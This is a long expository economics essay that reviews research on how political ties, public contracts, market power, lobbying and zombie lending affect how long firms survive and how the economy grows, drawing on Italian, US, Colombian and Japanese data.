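Local politicians in Italy can keep an ordinary job while in office. In *Connecting to Power* (2023), Akcigit, Baslandze and Lotti linked a national register of these politicians to the employment records of private firms from 1993 to 2014. They counted a firm as connected in any year it employed at least one serving politician, such as a town councilor or a mayor. Local governments issue permits and licenses and handle most of the paperwork that Italian firms face, so even a councilor may be useful to a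 firm.

About 112,000 of the 4.4 million firms had such a tie at some point. In a 2018 version of *Connecting to Power* (Akcigit, Baslandze and Lotti; revised in 2020), connected firms made up 4.5% of firms in the average industry but employed a third of all workers, and 45% of firms with more than 100 workers had a politician on staff.

Chance could explain much of this pattern. Serving politicians held roughly one in 300 jobs in the data. If they had chosen their employers at random, about 28% of firms with 100 workers would have employed at least one, as would about half of firms with 200. In 63% of cases, a firm got its first tie through someone who already worked there, so many firms did not go looking for a politician.

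### Why larger firms would pay for a tie

In the model that Akcigit and colleagues use, a tie costs a fixed amount each year and frees the firm from red tape, which otherwise adds a percentage $\tau$ to its labor costs. Suppose a firm would earn a yearly profit of $P$ without red tape. In the simplest version of the model, it earns $P/(1+\tau)$ with red tape, or $P - w$ if it pays $w$ for a tie. The tie is worth buying when

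$$P - w > \frac{P}{1+\tau}, \quad\text{or}\quad P > w\,\frac{1+\tau}{\tau}$$

If red tape adds 5% to labor costs and a political connection costs €50,000 a year, only firms that would earn more than €1.05 million should buy one. Smaller firms face the same 5% burden, but it costs them less than the connection would. If red tape added 10%, the threshold would fall to €550,000.

A political tie also makes the firm harder to replace. In the model, a firm exits when a newcomer with a better product takes its market. A newcomer without a tie has to pay for red tape, so its product must be more than 5% better to beat a connected firm, while any improvement is enough to beat an unconnected one. A newcomer with its own tie does not face this handicap.

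This second benefit can be worth more than the first. Suppose the interest rate is 5% and a tie lowers the yearly chance that a newcomer replaces the firm from 10% to 8%. The threshold then falls from €1.05 million to about €286,000. The €50,000 tie saves a firm of that size only about €14,000 a year in red tape, but it also raises the firm's expected life from 10 years to 12.5, and the extra years make up the difference.

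In Hopenhayn's model, help from the state keeps a firm open by covering some of its losses. Here the connected firm is always profitable and survives because better rivals can't enter the market. Both models predict that protected firms live longer, but a researcher looking for loss-making firms would miss those protected from competition.

### Market leaders, patents and newcomers

Large firms would employ more politicians even by chance, so politicians per worker is a fairer measure. *Supplement to "Connecting to Power"* (Akcigit, Baslandze and Lotti, 2023) ranks firms by employment within each industry and region. The market leader had about 0.3 more politicians per 100 white-collar workers than firms ranked sixth or lower. Among firms that applied for patents, the leader filed about 19 fewer applications per 100 white-collar workers. Akcigit and colleagues call this combination the leadership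 paradox.

The finding on patents is weaker than it looks, because the comparison includes only firms with at least one application that year, and the typical firm among them had exactly one. A workshop with five white-collar workers and one application has 20 applications per 100 such workers, while a company with 500 would need 100 applications to match it. Leaders would therefore tend to have a lower rate even if size didn't affect inventiveness. Leaders also had slightly fewer intangible assets, such as patents and software, relative to the value they added, and that measure doesn't have the same problem.

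With controls for size, assets and age, politically connected firms' employment grew 3 to 4 percentage points more per year than that of other firms, and their value added (sales minus purchased inputs) grew 1 to 4 points more. Their labor productivity grew 1 to 3 points less. If firms mainly used political ties to bring new technology to market, productivity should have risen along with size. The ties could instead have made hiring cheaper, but the results are also consistent with ties that brought in customers or cheap loans.

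In markets where the share of politically connected firms was 10 percentage points higher, the entry rate of new firms was about 0.3 points lower. Typical entry rates were between 5% and 9%. The association was about three times as strong in the most bureaucratic quarter of industries, and absent in the rest. Akcigit and colleagues measured bureaucracy by how often newspaper articles about an industry used words such as "license" or "red tape".

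The model predicts this because a political tie gives a firm an advantage over newcomers only if there is red tape to avoid. But an industry that is hard to enter for other reasons, such as the cost of a power station, may also have old, large firms that employ many politicians. Newcomers that did enter connected markets were more likely to have political ties themselves.

### How much longer do connected firms live?

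A simple comparison of survival curves exaggerates the effect of political ties. Akcigit and colleagues first grouped firms by the strongest tie they ever had, and the firms with the strongest ties lived longest. But a firm that closes after two years has had little time to employ a mayor, so long-lived firms would have more ties even if ties had no effect on survival.

Their Cox regressions avoid this problem by using each firm's ties at the time. They cover about 26 million yearly observations and control for size, market share, industry and year. The table shows the coefficients from the 2020 version as changes in the exit rate. The last two rows are based on the coefficient on the logarithm of employment, −0.415, multiplied by the logarithm of 2 and of 10.

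| Difference between firms | Change in log hazard | Change in exit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Any politician on staff | −0.088 | −8% |
| Politician from the local governing majority | −0.109 | −10% |
| High-ranking politician, such as a mayor | −0.275 | −24% |
| Twice as many workers | −0.288 | −25% |
| Ten times as many workers | −0.956 | −62% |

The coefficient for a high-ranking politician is the sum of −0.067 for having any tie and −0.208 for the politician's rank. A firm with a mayor on staff therefore has about the same exit rate as an unconnected firm almost twice its size. A firm with an ordinary tie has about the same exit rate as an unconnected firm with 24% more workers.

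These differences are modest for firms that are already fairly safe. If firms have a 2% chance of exit each year, about 82 in 100 survive ten years. About 83 would survive with an ordinary political tie, and about 86 with a tie to a high-ranking politician.

Political ties can therefore explain only a little of the survival gap between large and small firms. Controlling for ties, a firm with 200 workers has a log hazard 1.24 lower than a firm with 10. If 45% of the larger firms have an ordinary tie and none of the smaller ones do, ties lower the larger group's average log hazard by another 0.04. Even if all those ties were to high-ranking politicians, the reduction would be 0.12, about a tenth of the effect of size.

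The rest may not be due to efficiency, because the regressions leave out productivity, debt and profits, and size could also reflect easier credit or a better chance of rescue. The regressions also count only politicians on the payroll as connections, so a company whose owner is friends with a minister would appear unconnected. If such friendships help firms survive, the measured effect of connections is too small.

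The estimated effect could also be too large for other reasons. Politicians may prefer to work for stable firms, and a failing firm may lose its politician before it closes. The link between a politician's rank and the firm's survival is some evidence that influence matters, since a stable employer should appeal to a councilor as much as to a mayor, but a mayor may have a wider choice of employers. The published version by Akcigit and colleagues also reports that connected firms are more likely to survive.

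### Narrow elections

Akcigit and colleagues used local elections to test whether political ties cause firms to grow. Of the 36,513 municipal elections in their data, 2,395 had a winning margin of 2 percentage points or less. They compared firms that already employed a politician from the narrowly winning party with firms that already employed one from the narrowly losing party. The party in power won about half of the closest races, which suggests that the outcomes were close to random.

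In the year after the election, employment grew 3.9 percentage points more at firms on the winning side than at firms on the losing side. Labor productivity growth did not clearly differ. The two groups had grown at similar rates before the election, so it is hard to attribute the gap to better management.

In the supplement, Akcigit and colleagues leave out firms whose winning politician had left by the next year, and the gap grows to 7.9 points. This figure is less trustworthy, since politicians may leave because a firm is shrinking, and dropping such firms only from the winning side makes the winners look better.

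All the firms in this comparison had a politician on staff, so the result measures the advantage of employing a more powerful politician over a less powerful one. Part of the gap also comes from harm to the firms on the losing side. According to *Connecting to power*, a summary of the research by the same economists in Microeconomic Insights, firms tied to narrow losers did especially badly, worse than firms whose politicians lost by a wide margin. Akcigit and colleagues suggest that the narrow losers' firms had been counting on a contract or permit that never came, or had spent heavily on the campaign.

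The election results in the 2020 version and the supplement are about growth, finance and investment, though the published paper's abstract could be read as saying that the elections confirm the effect on survival too. The evidence that political ties lengthen a firm's life therefore comes from the Cox regressions, which can't rule out unmeasured differences between firms.

The growth results may contain some indirect evidence about survival, because the measure of employment growth counts a drop to zero workers as −200%. If the share of firms that dropped to zero workers were 2 percentage points lower on the winning side, that alone would produce a growth gap of about 4 points. The true difference in that share is probably smaller, since ordinary hiring must matter too, but closures may explain part of the gap.

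### Public contracts

Winning public contracts is more strongly linked to survival than employing politicians is. Italian contract winners had an exit rate about 52% lower than companies of similar size, age and productivity, compared with 8% lower for firms with an ordinary political connection. The two figures cover different periods and use different controls, but a difference is plausible because a contract brings in money directly, while a councilor on staff may do nothing for the firm.

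The evidence that contracts cause the difference is also better, because the evidence from close auctions described earlier includes survival, unlike the evidence from close elections. Besides the drop in exits after 36 months, the 2021 draft of *Procuring Survival* by Cappelletti and Giuffrida reports that winning raised survival after 24 months by almost 2 percentage points from a base of 98%, so almost none of the narrow winners had closed by then.

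A firm's need to finish contracted work before closing can't fully explain why winning a contract helps it stay open, because the median contract had ended about two and a half years before the 36-month mark. But the 2021 draft found that winning a contract makes later wins more likely, and that winners' earnings depend increasingly on public customers. Part of the survival gain after three years may therefore come from later contracts rather than the first.

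A wider comparison, which controls for size, age and productivity, found that the gap in survival between companies that sell to the government and those that do not reached 20 percentage points after ten years. This figure is less reliable than the auction results because companies that keep selling to the government for a decade may differ from others in many ways.

Winning a contract did not make firms more productive. It did not increase their total revenue either, according to the 2024 version of the paper by Cappelletti, Giuffrida and Rovigatti, because public sales replaced private ones. Winners probably survived longer because they could borrow more easily, since lenders can be fairly sure that a government will pay its bills.

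It is not clear that helping contract winners live longer counts as protection. Some sound firms close only because they cannot borrow, as in the model by Bornstein and Castillo-Martinez. A contract that gets such a firm through a cash shortage prevents a wasteful closure, but a contract could instead keep a poor firm alive at the expense of a better rival. The auction results show that winners live longer without becoming more productive, but not how many of the firms saved were worth saving.

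Some governments choose to buy from weaker firms. Cappelletti and Giuffrida note that about a quarter of the US federal procurement budget goes to small or minority-owned firms under programs run without regard to their effect on productivity. Such programs would narrow the survival gap between large and small firms.

Cappelletti, Giuffrida and Rovigatti (2022) found that contracts improved firms' survival more when they were long and when decentralized buyers awarded them. Local buyers may be more open to favoritism, but they may also offer steadier repeat business. The effect of longer contracts is easier to explain, since they give the firm and its bank more certainty.

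### Do ties win contracts?

Political connections could help a firm survive mainly by increasing its sales to the government, if politicians steer contracts to firms they know. A 2013 study by Cingano and Pinotti, as described by Akcigit and colleagues, supports this. It found that, among Italian manufacturers with at least 50 employees, connected firms had higher revenues, mainly because public demand shifted toward them. *Political Connections and Misallocation of Procurement Contracts* (Brugués, Brugués and Giambra, 2018) found that connected firms in Ecuador were more likely to win contracts that officials could award at their discretion.

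Akcigit and colleagues found that industries selling more of their output to the public sector did not have a higher share of politically connected firms, but industries with more bureaucracy did. An increase of one standard deviation in their measure of bureaucracy was associated with a 44% higher share of connected firms.

The two findings are compatible because a building firm with a councilor on staff may win a public contract over a rival without one, even if builders as a whole employ few politicians. Akcigit and colleagues accept that favors in lending or contracts could produce results much like those of their model, but they do not measure how much each channel contributes.

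### When a patron falls

A firm that relies on one politician may suffer when that politician loses power. The best-known evidence is the Indonesian study mentioned earlier, *Estimating the Value of Political Connections* (Fisman, 2001), which used a ranking of listed firms by their dependence on Suharto. When rumors spread about his health, the shares of more dependent firms fell further than those of less dependent ones, and the gap widened when the news was worse. As in the US cases described earlier, these falls show that investors valued the ties, but Fisman did not measure whether any of the firms closed.

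Evidence from close elections in Italy comes closer to showing how losing a political patron affects the business itself, because firms connected to the losing side fell behind in employment as well as in investors' expectations. But most of these firms could presumably wait for the next election, usually held every five years.

Ties can also harm a firm while the patron is still in power. In Argentina, companies with political ties were worth less to investors when the government appointed directors to their boards, but not when the ties took other forms, according to *When political connections actually harm firm value*, from the business school ESCP. Unlike a politician on the payroll, who works for the firm, a government-appointed director has a say in how it is run and, ESCP explains, can push it toward political goals.

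Political control could lower a company's value and still help it survive. A government that makes a company keep unneeded workers lowers its profits, but the same government may be reluctant to let it close.

### Greasing the wheels

Political ties may help a good firm get past a bad rule, an idea economists call the "greasing wheels" hypothesis. If a permit takes two years for no good reason, a firm that gets it in two months through a friend at the town hall can start producing sooner, and its customers gain too. According to the opposing "grabbing hand" hypothesis, connected firms use their ties to take business or public money that would otherwise go to others.

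Some of the Italian evidence fits the first hypothesis. Political ties are most common where red tape is heaviest, and a firm that avoids red tape wastes less. Microeconomic Insights reports that the bureaucratic burden lowers Italy's output by an estimated 4%.

In the model, political ties help firms large enough to pay for them, rather than good firms in general. A small firm with a product 3% better than the leader's would have to pay for red tape that the leader avoids, so it doesn't enter the market. Politicians may also have less reason to simplify the rules if firms pay them for help with those rules. Before any controls, politicians employed by firms earned 21% more than their co-workers, and the premium rose with their political rank.

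Subsidies show more directly whom politicians favor. Cingano, Palomba and colleagues (2025) studied Italian investment subsidies awarded partly by objective rules and partly by local politicians' preferences. The firms that politicians preferred created more jobs, so favoritism alone doesn't explain the politicians' choices, but each job cost more. Using only the objective rules would have lowered the cost per job by 11%, while relying only on politicians would have raised it by 42%.

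Akcigit and colleagues tried to weigh the benefits of political ties against their costs for the whole economy. Connected firms produce about a third of output and avoid red tape, which raises total output by 1.2%. But ties also reduce entry by new firms, which account for about a third of productivity growth. They estimate that lower entry cuts yearly growth from 1% to 0.88%, which lowers the present value of future output by 3%, leaving a net loss of 1.8%.

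The size of the loss depends on a questionable step. The estimate of how much ties reduce entry is the regression coefficient multiplied by 45%, the share of large firms that are connected. But the regression used the connected share of all firms in a market, which averages about 4.5%. With this lower figure, the loss from reduced entry would be about 0.3% of output instead of 3%, and ties would raise output by about 0.9% overall. The 45% figure fits the model better, since in the model the leader's tie keeps newcomers out, but the coefficient does not measure the effect of leaders' ties.

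The estimated benefit is uncertain too. Akcigit and colleagues estimated that ties bring firms and their politicians about €11,000 in extra income. They assumed that all of it came from avoiding red tape and used it to calculate how much red tape costs. If some came from contracts that rivals would otherwise have won, the gain to the economy would be smaller than 1.2%. The Italian data are therefore better evidence that ties help connected firms than that they make the country poorer or richer.

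## Does market power lengthen a firm's life, and does it pay for political influence?

In the model of Italian firms, a political tie helps a firm survive by making it harder for better rivals to take its market. A firm that faces little competition for other reasons can have the same advantage without one. Market power may also lead firms to spend more on politics.

### How market power can keep a firm open

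Suppose two factories each make a million units a year at a cost of $80 per unit, plus $10 million in fixed costs. The first competes with factories in other regions and sells at $92, so it earns $2 million. The second has no close competitors and sells at $110, so it earns $20 million. Then a rise in local electricity prices adds $10 per unit to both factories' costs. The first factory can't raise its price, because its competitors buy their power elsewhere, so it loses $8 million a year. The second still earns $10 million. If each has $12 million in savings, the first runs out of money in the second year, even though the two are equally productive.

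If the shock hit the competitors too, the market price would probably rise, and the weaker factory could recover much of the extra cost. Market power therefore helps most against shocks that other firms don't share. It also helps when demand falls. Before the shock, the factory without competitors could have lost two-thirds of its sales before becoming unprofitable, while the factory with competitors could have lost only a sixth.

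A high price does not always protect a firm from losses, though. If the factory without competitors had to spend another $18 million a year on research and advertising to keep its position, it would earn only $2 million, and the same shock would turn that profit into an $8 million loss.

A firm may also keep others out by controlling a patent or a scarce input. For much of the 20th century, De Beers controlled most of the world's supply of rough diamonds. But patents expire, and sales can then fall quickly. Pfizer lost US patent protection for its cholesterol drug Lipitor in November 2011, and worldwide sales of the drug fell from about $9.6 billion that year to $3.9 billion the next. Pfizer had other drugs to sell, but a company with only one drug might not have survived.

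Buying a rival is another way to avoid competition. Suppose a company earns $100 million from a drug, and a startup would have to spend $20 million to finish a competing one. With both drugs on the market, the startup would earn $30 million and the company's profit would fall to $40 million. The project is worth $10 million to the startup, but the company would pay up to $60 million to stop it. If the company bought the startup and could earn $110 million by selling both drugs, it would still close the project, because finishing it would cost $20 million and bring in only $10 million more.

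*Killer Acquisitions*, a 2021 study of drug companies by Cunningham, Ederer and Ma, found that buyers were less likely to continue developing an acquired project if it overlapped with their own products, especially if they faced little competition. Companies drop many projects because they are unpromising, but that should be just as true of projects that don't overlap, so it is unlikely to explain the difference. The study estimated that 5.3–7.4% of the acquisitions in its data served to end a competing project. These acquisitions were especially common just below the size at which a buyer has to notify the antitrust authorities.

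Reporting a deal to the authorities does not usually lead to a long investigation either. US authorities asked for more information about only 2.2–3.9% of reported deals each year between 2010 and 2019, according to *Political Power and Market Power* (Cowgill, Prat and Valletti, 2024).

### Evidence on exit

The drug study measured whether projects continued, not how long the buyers lasted. *Trade Reforms and Market Selection*, by Eslava, Haltiwanger and colleagues, offers more direct evidence from Colombian factories between 1982 and 1998. They had data on the prices of each factory's products and materials, so they could split its profit margin into productivity, demand, input costs and the markup of price over cost. All four helped explain which factories closed.

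Colombia also cut its average effective tariff from 62.5% in 1989 to 26.6% in 1992, with larger cuts in some industries than in others. Eslava and colleagues found that productivity had a stronger effect on whether a factory closed where foreign competition increased more. This suggests that high tariffs had been keeping some unproductive factories open. But a tariff protects every domestic producer in an industry, so this is weak evidence of how much longer one dominant firm survives because of its position. A company can also close a factory and stay in business.

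Even a strong link between high markups and survival would be hard to interpret. Firms with thin margins close first, so the survivors would have higher markups on average even if markups had no effect on survival after the first few years. The best-known research on markups covers profits and prices, not exit.

### The dispute over rising markups

*The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications* (De Loecker, Eeckhout and Unger, 2020) estimates that the average markup at US firms rose from 21% above marginal cost (the cost of making one more unit) in 1980 to 61% in 2016. The median markup did not change. The increase came mostly from firms whose markups were already high, and from customers moving to those firms. Average profit rates rose from 1% to 8%. If these estimates are right, the firms with the highest markups have a much larger margin to absorb shocks than they used to.

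Company accounts do not report marginal cost, so De Loecker and colleagues inferred the ratio of price to marginal cost, $\mu$, from

$$\mu = \theta \times \frac{\text{sales}}{\text{cost of goods sold}}$$

Here $\theta$ is the percentage by which output rises when a firm uses 1% more of the inputs in its cost of goods sold, such as materials and factory labor. If $\theta$ is 0.85 and sales are 1.5 times the cost of goods sold, the ratio of price to marginal cost is 0.85 × 1.5 = 1.275, a markup of 27.5%.

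Benkard, Miller and Yurukoglu (2026) commented on *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications* and found that its code dropped 27% of the available observations, which the article did not mention. Most of the dropped observations came from firms that did not report selling and administrative expenses separately, at times including Ford, Delta and UPS. These firms tended to have lower markups, and the difference grew over time. When these firms were included and financial firms were excluded, the average markup rose only from just under 30% in the mid-1980s to about 35% in 2016.

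They had good reason to treat finance separately, because the data include the interest a lender receives in its sales but usually exclude the interest it pays from its cost of goods sold. A lender that receives $10 billion in interest, pays $8 billion in interest and has $1 billion in other costs would appear to have sales ten times its costs. By this method, the mortgage company Fannie Mae had a markup of 2,130% in 2016.

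De Loecker and colleagues replied that a few unusual drug companies had distorted the new results. Benkard and colleagues then removed the whole drug industry and got similar results. This makes the reply unconvincing, but the method has other problems. Fernald, Gandhi and colleagues (2025), in *Micro and Macro Perspectives on Production-Based Markups*, point out that an estimated markup is a residual, so any error in the data or the model ends up in it. Baker and Scott Morton still think that US market power has grown for decades, because studies with different methods and weaknesses reach the same conclusion.

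Part of the original result holds up in the fuller data. The highest markups rose, though by about half as much, and sales moved toward the firms that charge them. However, existing firms lowered their markups on average. Suppose one of two firms in a market cuts its markup from 10% to 5% and the other cuts its markup from 80% to 70%, while the second firm's share of sales grows from 20% to 50%. The average markup, weighted by sales, rises from 24% to 37.5% even though both firms lowered theirs.

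This kind of shift could happen because superstar firms win customers, even if competition has not weakened. Whatever the cause, firms with high markups and growing sales are probably safer than they were, unless their fixed costs have grown just as fast.

### Has market power reduced entry?

New firms normally enter an industry when profits there are high. *The Failure of Free Entry* (Gutiérrez and Philippon, 2019) found that, until the late 1990s, more US firms entered industries where existing firms had high market values relative to their assets. After that, the link disappeared. The paper attributed the change to regulation and lobbying rather than to technology that made entry more expensive. If high profits no longer attract newcomers, established firms can keep earning them for longer.

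But Albrecht and Decker (2026), in *Markups and Business Dynamism across Industries*, found that industries where markups rose more between the 1980s and the 2010s did not tend to have larger declines in entry, and more often had smaller ones. This is evidence against growing market power being the main reason for the decline in entry. Their 2025 draft used several measures of markups and also examined job reallocation and fast-growing firms. Some tests that counted all new firms equally showed a modest link between rising markups and falling entry, but tests that gave more weight to new firms with more workers did not.

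Errors in measuring markups could hide a real link, although they would not easily explain why the opposite pattern was more common. The two studies can also both be right. A licensing rule may keep newcomers out without raising markups if the existing firms still compete with one another. A superstar firm with high markups may create openings for new suppliers when it takes over an industry. The rise in markups seems unlikely to explain most of the fall in entry.

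### Do firms lobby more after a merger?

If market power pays for influence, as in the vicious circle that Zingales described, firms should spend more on politics after they gain market power. Cowgill and colleagues tested this with mergers. In their model, two firms sell the same product, and a regulator can favor them, for instance by keeping out imports. A favor of size $R$ raises the price buyers would pay for any given quantity by $R$. The combined profits of the two firms are

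$$\tfrac{2}{9}(A + R - 1)^2 \;\text{ if they compete,} \qquad \tfrac{1}{4}(A + R - 1)^2 \;\text{ if they merge.}$$

Here $A$ is the size of the market and 1 is the cost of a unit. Competing firms lose part of the benefit because each sells more to win customers from the other, which lowers the price. Since one quarter is 12.5% more than two ninths, any favor is worth 12.5% more to the merged firm.

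The regulator would prefer to grant no favors, so the firms must compensate it with something it values, such as campaign money or useful information. If $A$ is 11 and the regulator's discomfort with a favor of size $R$ is $R^2$, a merger raises the favor from 2.9 to 3.3 and lobbying spending from 8.2 to 11.1. But a merger could reduce lobbying if the two firms had been lobbying against each other.

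The data cover about 15,000 US companies, most of them publicly traded, from 1999 to 2017. A merged firm usually spends more on lobbying than either of its parts did, even if the merger doesn't change their combined spending. Cowgill and colleagues therefore added up the lobbying spending of companies that would later merge, and tested whether the total rose after the merger. They also controlled for total revenue.

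The paper estimated the effect of mergers on political spending in two ways. The first, an event study, compared merging firms' spending before and after each merger with other firms' spending over the same period. But companies choose when to merge, and might do so when they have other reasons to lobby. The second method therefore used merger waves in a company's industries to predict when it would merge.

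| Average change after a merger | Event study | Merger waves |
|---|---|---|
| Lobbying per half-year | +$69,000 to $74,000 | +$142,000 to $179,000 |
| Campaign contributions per half-year | +$3,900 to $4,500 | +$9,400 to $11,100 |
| Chance of having started in-house lobbying | +1.5 points | +6.7 to 7.3 points |

The increase in lobbying is about 15–35% of what merging firms spent on average. The results for campaign contributions are weaker and could partly be due to chance. Trade associations also spent $154,000 to $209,000 more on lobbying per half-year after each merger in their industries.

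Lobbying increased more when the merging companies were in the same line of business, as we would expect if market power is the reason. In the event study, the estimated increase was $83,000 per half-year for a merger within one narrow industry and $51,000 if the companies operated in five industries. There was little sign that companies had raised their lobbying in the six months before a merger to get it approved. Managers also didn't spend more time on political risks in calls with investors after the merger, so the extra lobbying was probably not a defense against new hostility from politicians.

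The merger waves are a weaker part of the evidence, because new regulation can set off a wave of mergers and also give companies more to lobby about. Cowgill and colleagues got similar results from the event study when they compared companies only with others in the same industry and half-year, but a new rule may affect some companies in an industry more than others. They also cite a 2023 study by McCarty and Shahshahani that found no strong relationship between how concentrated an industry is and how concentrated its lobbying is.

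Even if mergers cause more lobbying, the lobbying must also earn enough to protect the firm, and Cowgill and colleagues did not measure what it achieved. Their model implies that it achieves little. In the numerical example, the merged firm spends 11.1 on a favor that adds 19.4 to its profit, and the formulas imply that it always spends more than half of what the favor earns. The largest lobbying estimate in the table, about $360,000 a year, would then bring in less than $720,000 a year in extra profit. The merging companies had average sales of about $6 billion a year, so this would hardly affect their chance of survival. Lobbying can matter much for survival only if it costs far less, relative to what it buys, than in the model.

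### Who lobbies

About 84% of the firms that Cowgill and colleagues studied reported no federal lobbying between 1999 and 2017, counting companies that later merged as one firm. Those that did lobby spent an average of $670,000 a year, but the median was $56,000, so a few firms account for most of the money. Half of the firms that went through a merger lobbied at some point, compared with 12% of the rest.

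Lobbying is more common in other samples. In *Corporate Stances on Societal Issues in the US* (2026), 78% of 836 companies filed at least one lobbying report between 2008 and 2025, though those companies are probably larger on average. Lobbying reports also miss small amounts, because a company now has to report its own lobbying only if it spends more than $16,000 in a quarter.

*The Dynamics of Firm Lobbying* (Kerr, Lincoln and Mishra, 2014) found that few firms lobby, that most of those that do are large, and that firms that start lobbying tend to continue. It attributed all three patterns to the cost of getting started, such as hiring people who know the right officials. When the US limit on visas for skilled workers was about to tighten, most of the firms that began to lobby on immigration were already lobbying on something else. Cowgill and colleagues found that after a company set up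 its own lobbying team, it lobbied in 87% of the remaining half-years.

A start-up cost for lobbying favors firms that expect to last, because they can spread it over more years. Firms that hire lobbyists would therefore tend to be long-lived even if lobbying did nothing to help them survive.

### What lobbying brings in

Several studies find that companies that lobby are worth more to investors, but this may be partly because successful companies can better afford lobbyists. Akey and colleagues describe a 2016 study by Borisov, Goldman and Gupta that addressed this problem by using a bribery scandal that made lobbying less useful to some companies for reasons unrelated to their business. The study concluded that lobbying had been adding to their value.

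In a 2018 paper, *The Effects of Firms' Lobbying on Resource Misallocation*, Huneeus and Kim estimated that 10% more spending on lobbying raises a firm's revenue by 3%. They used the political geography of firms' locations to isolate the effect of lobbying. In their model, lobbying moves workers and capital to firms that use them less well, and lowers US productivity by 22%.

These effects are hard to believe. They imply that a company with $1 billion in sales and a lobbying budget of $670,000 would gain $30 million in sales by spending another $67,000 on lobbying. The cost of getting started could explain why most firms don't lobby, but not why firms that already lobby don't spend more. The estimate may partly reflect other advantages of being located near powerful politicians.

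Sobel and Graefe-Anderson (2014), in *The Relationship between Political Connections and the Financial Performance of Industries*, found no robust link between US companies' political spending and their performance, but did find one between that spending and executive pay. They concluded that managers, not shareholders, get most of the benefit. They acknowledge, however, that lobbying may prevent a law that would hurt a company, and that such a success would be hard to see in the company's results.

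Troubled firms appear to lobby more, which could hide some of the benefit of lobbying. *Corporate Distress and Lobbying* (Adelino and Dinç, 2014) found that nonfinancial companies in weaker financial health, judged by the cost of insuring their debt, lobbied more around the US stimulus law of 2009. Companies that spent more on lobbying were more likely to receive stimulus money. The study did not test whether the money kept them in business.

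Lobbying did not save Solyndra, a maker of solar panels that received more than $535 million under the same law. According to Sobel and Graefe-Anderson, Solyndra raised its spending on lobbying from $160,000 a year in 2008 and 2009 to $550,000 a year in 2010 and 2011. All 11 of its lobbyists had worked in government. The company went bankrupt in September 2011.

### Why is there so little money in politics?

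If lobbying could buy valuable protection, companies should spend far more on it than they do. The average firm in Cowgill and colleagues' data spent about 86 cents on federal lobbying for every $10,000 of revenue. Akey and colleagues put all US federal election spending in 2024 at $14.8 billion, including money from people and groups with no business interest. Together with $4.4 billion in lobbying, that is less than 0.3% of federal government spending that year.

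One explanation for low political spending is that it buys little. Akey and colleagues note that relatively few studies show a causal effect of firms' political connections on how legislators vote. But politicians can also change or block a bill before anyone votes on it. A company that wants one clause in a long bill may not need to spend much, particularly if nobody is lobbying against it. Low spending is therefore better evidence against companies buying whole policies than against their getting small, profitable exceptions.

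### How dominant firms lose their position

Market power often fails to protect a firm from a new kind of product. Nokia sold around 40% of the world's mobile phones in 2008, but it sold its phone business to Microsoft in 2014, after smartphones took over. Kodak dominated the US market for photographic film but filed for bankruptcy in 2012. Blockbuster had about 9,000 video rental stores in 2004, filed for bankruptcy in 2010, and had closed its last company-owned stores by early 2014.

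The factory example suggests why. A firm with high margins can survive a two-thirds fall in sales, but not the near disappearance of its market. Patents on film or control of the best store locations were of little use once customers stopped wanting film or rented discs. Stronger political ties might not have helped much either, because a government would have had to hold back digital cameras or online video, which many other companies wanted to succeed.

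Of Blockbuster, Nokia and Kodak, only Blockbuster closed down. Nokia still makes network equipment, and Kodak came out of bankruptcy as a much smaller company. Both had other businesses, patents and cash from their years of dominance. Three cases cannot show how often this happens, but they suggest that past market power may do more to help a company survive than to help it stay dominant.

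## Does keeping protected firms alive slow growth?

A company that survives on someone else's money keeps workers, buildings and customers that other companies could have had. Economists have mostly studied this problem by looking at *zombie firms*, which cannot cover their interest payments from profit but keep getting credit. Their protection usually comes from a bank rather than a government, although the bank may be relying on government support.

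### How a zombie firm holds back others

Suppose a building company owes more than it can ever repay, but its bank keeps lending. The company needs cash, so it bids low for contracts, and healthier builders have to match its prices or lose the work. It also keeps its bricklayers and cranes, which makes both more expensive for everyone else. The healthier builders earn less, so they invest less and have less collateral for loans. Someone with a better way to build houses may see the thin profits and decide not to start a company.

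Caballero, Hoshi and Kashyap (2008), in *Zombie Lending and Depressed Restructuring in Japan*, put this into a model with a productivity cutoff like Hopenhayn's, except that owners look only at the current year's profit and costs rise as the market gets more crowded. The table applies their equations to an industry that starts with 100 firms. The recession hurts every firm as much as a loss of productivity equal to 24% of the gap between the best and worst existing firms. (Yearly turnover in the model is unrealistically high, which keeps the algebra simple.)

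| | Firms that close | Firms that open | Firms left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the recession | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Recession without protection | 62 | 38 | 76 |
| Recession in which banks prevent the extra closures | 50 | 34 | 84 |

The banks keep out four new firms by saving 12 old ones. Each of the four would have been more productive than any of the 12, even after the cost of starting up. Protection leaves more firms in business, so a government that looks only at closures could think the protection had worked.

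### Japan in the 1990s

Japanese stock prices fell by about 60% in the three years after their 1989 peak, and commercial land prices fell by about half in the ten years after 1992. Many companies could no longer repay their banks. If a bank classified such a loan as at risk, it usually had to set aside 70% of the loan's value, compared with at most 15% if it eased the terms instead. According to Caballero and colleagues, many banks kept lending to insolvent companies and gambled that the companies would recover or that the government would bail them out.

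Researchers identified zombies among listed companies by estimating the least interest a healthy company could have paid, based on banks' best lending rates and the lowest recent rates on bonds. Suppose a company had ¥10 billion in short-term loans and ¥10 billion in long-term loans, when the best rates were 2% and 3% respectively. It should have paid at least ¥500 million a year. If it paid only ¥400 million, its bank was subsidizing it, and it counted as a zombie. The measure ignores profits, so industries with many zombies won't look unprofitable simply because of how zombies are defined.

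Zombies made up 5–15% of the companies until 1993 and more than 25% in every year after 1994. They held only about 15% of all assets by the early 2000s, because many were small. Their share of assets rose from 3% to 10% in manufacturing and from 4% to 20% in construction. Foreign competition may explain part of the difference, since it would have made manufacturers more expensive to protect. Foreign companies took over several troubled Japanese carmakers that banks might otherwise have kept going.

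When the zombie share of an industry's assets was 10 percentage points higher, healthy companies' yearly investment was lower by 2.3% of their capital, and zombies' by 1.4% of theirs. An industry slump could explain lower investment in both groups, but it less easily explains the extra 0.9 percentage points at healthy companies, unless they respond more strongly to a slump than zombies do.

By this estimate, the typical healthy wholesaler lost investment worth 43% of its capital between 1993 and 2002, or more than three and a half years of normal investment. The figure falls to 17%, or more than a year of normal investment, if it includes only the extra effect on healthy companies. The evidence on jobs is weaker. Healthy companies hired less in industries with more zombies, but after Caballero and colleagues controlled for each company's sales growth, the difference could have been due to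 chance. They found no effect when they ran the investment test on US companies from 1995 to 2004, which suggests that the method does not automatically produce the Japanese result.

### Newer evidence from Europe and Asia

Later studies usually call a firm a zombie if it is at least ten years old and its profits have been too low to cover its interest payments for three years in a row. *The Walking Dead?*, an OECD working paper, found that healthy firms invested less and hired more slowly in industries where zombies held more of the capital.

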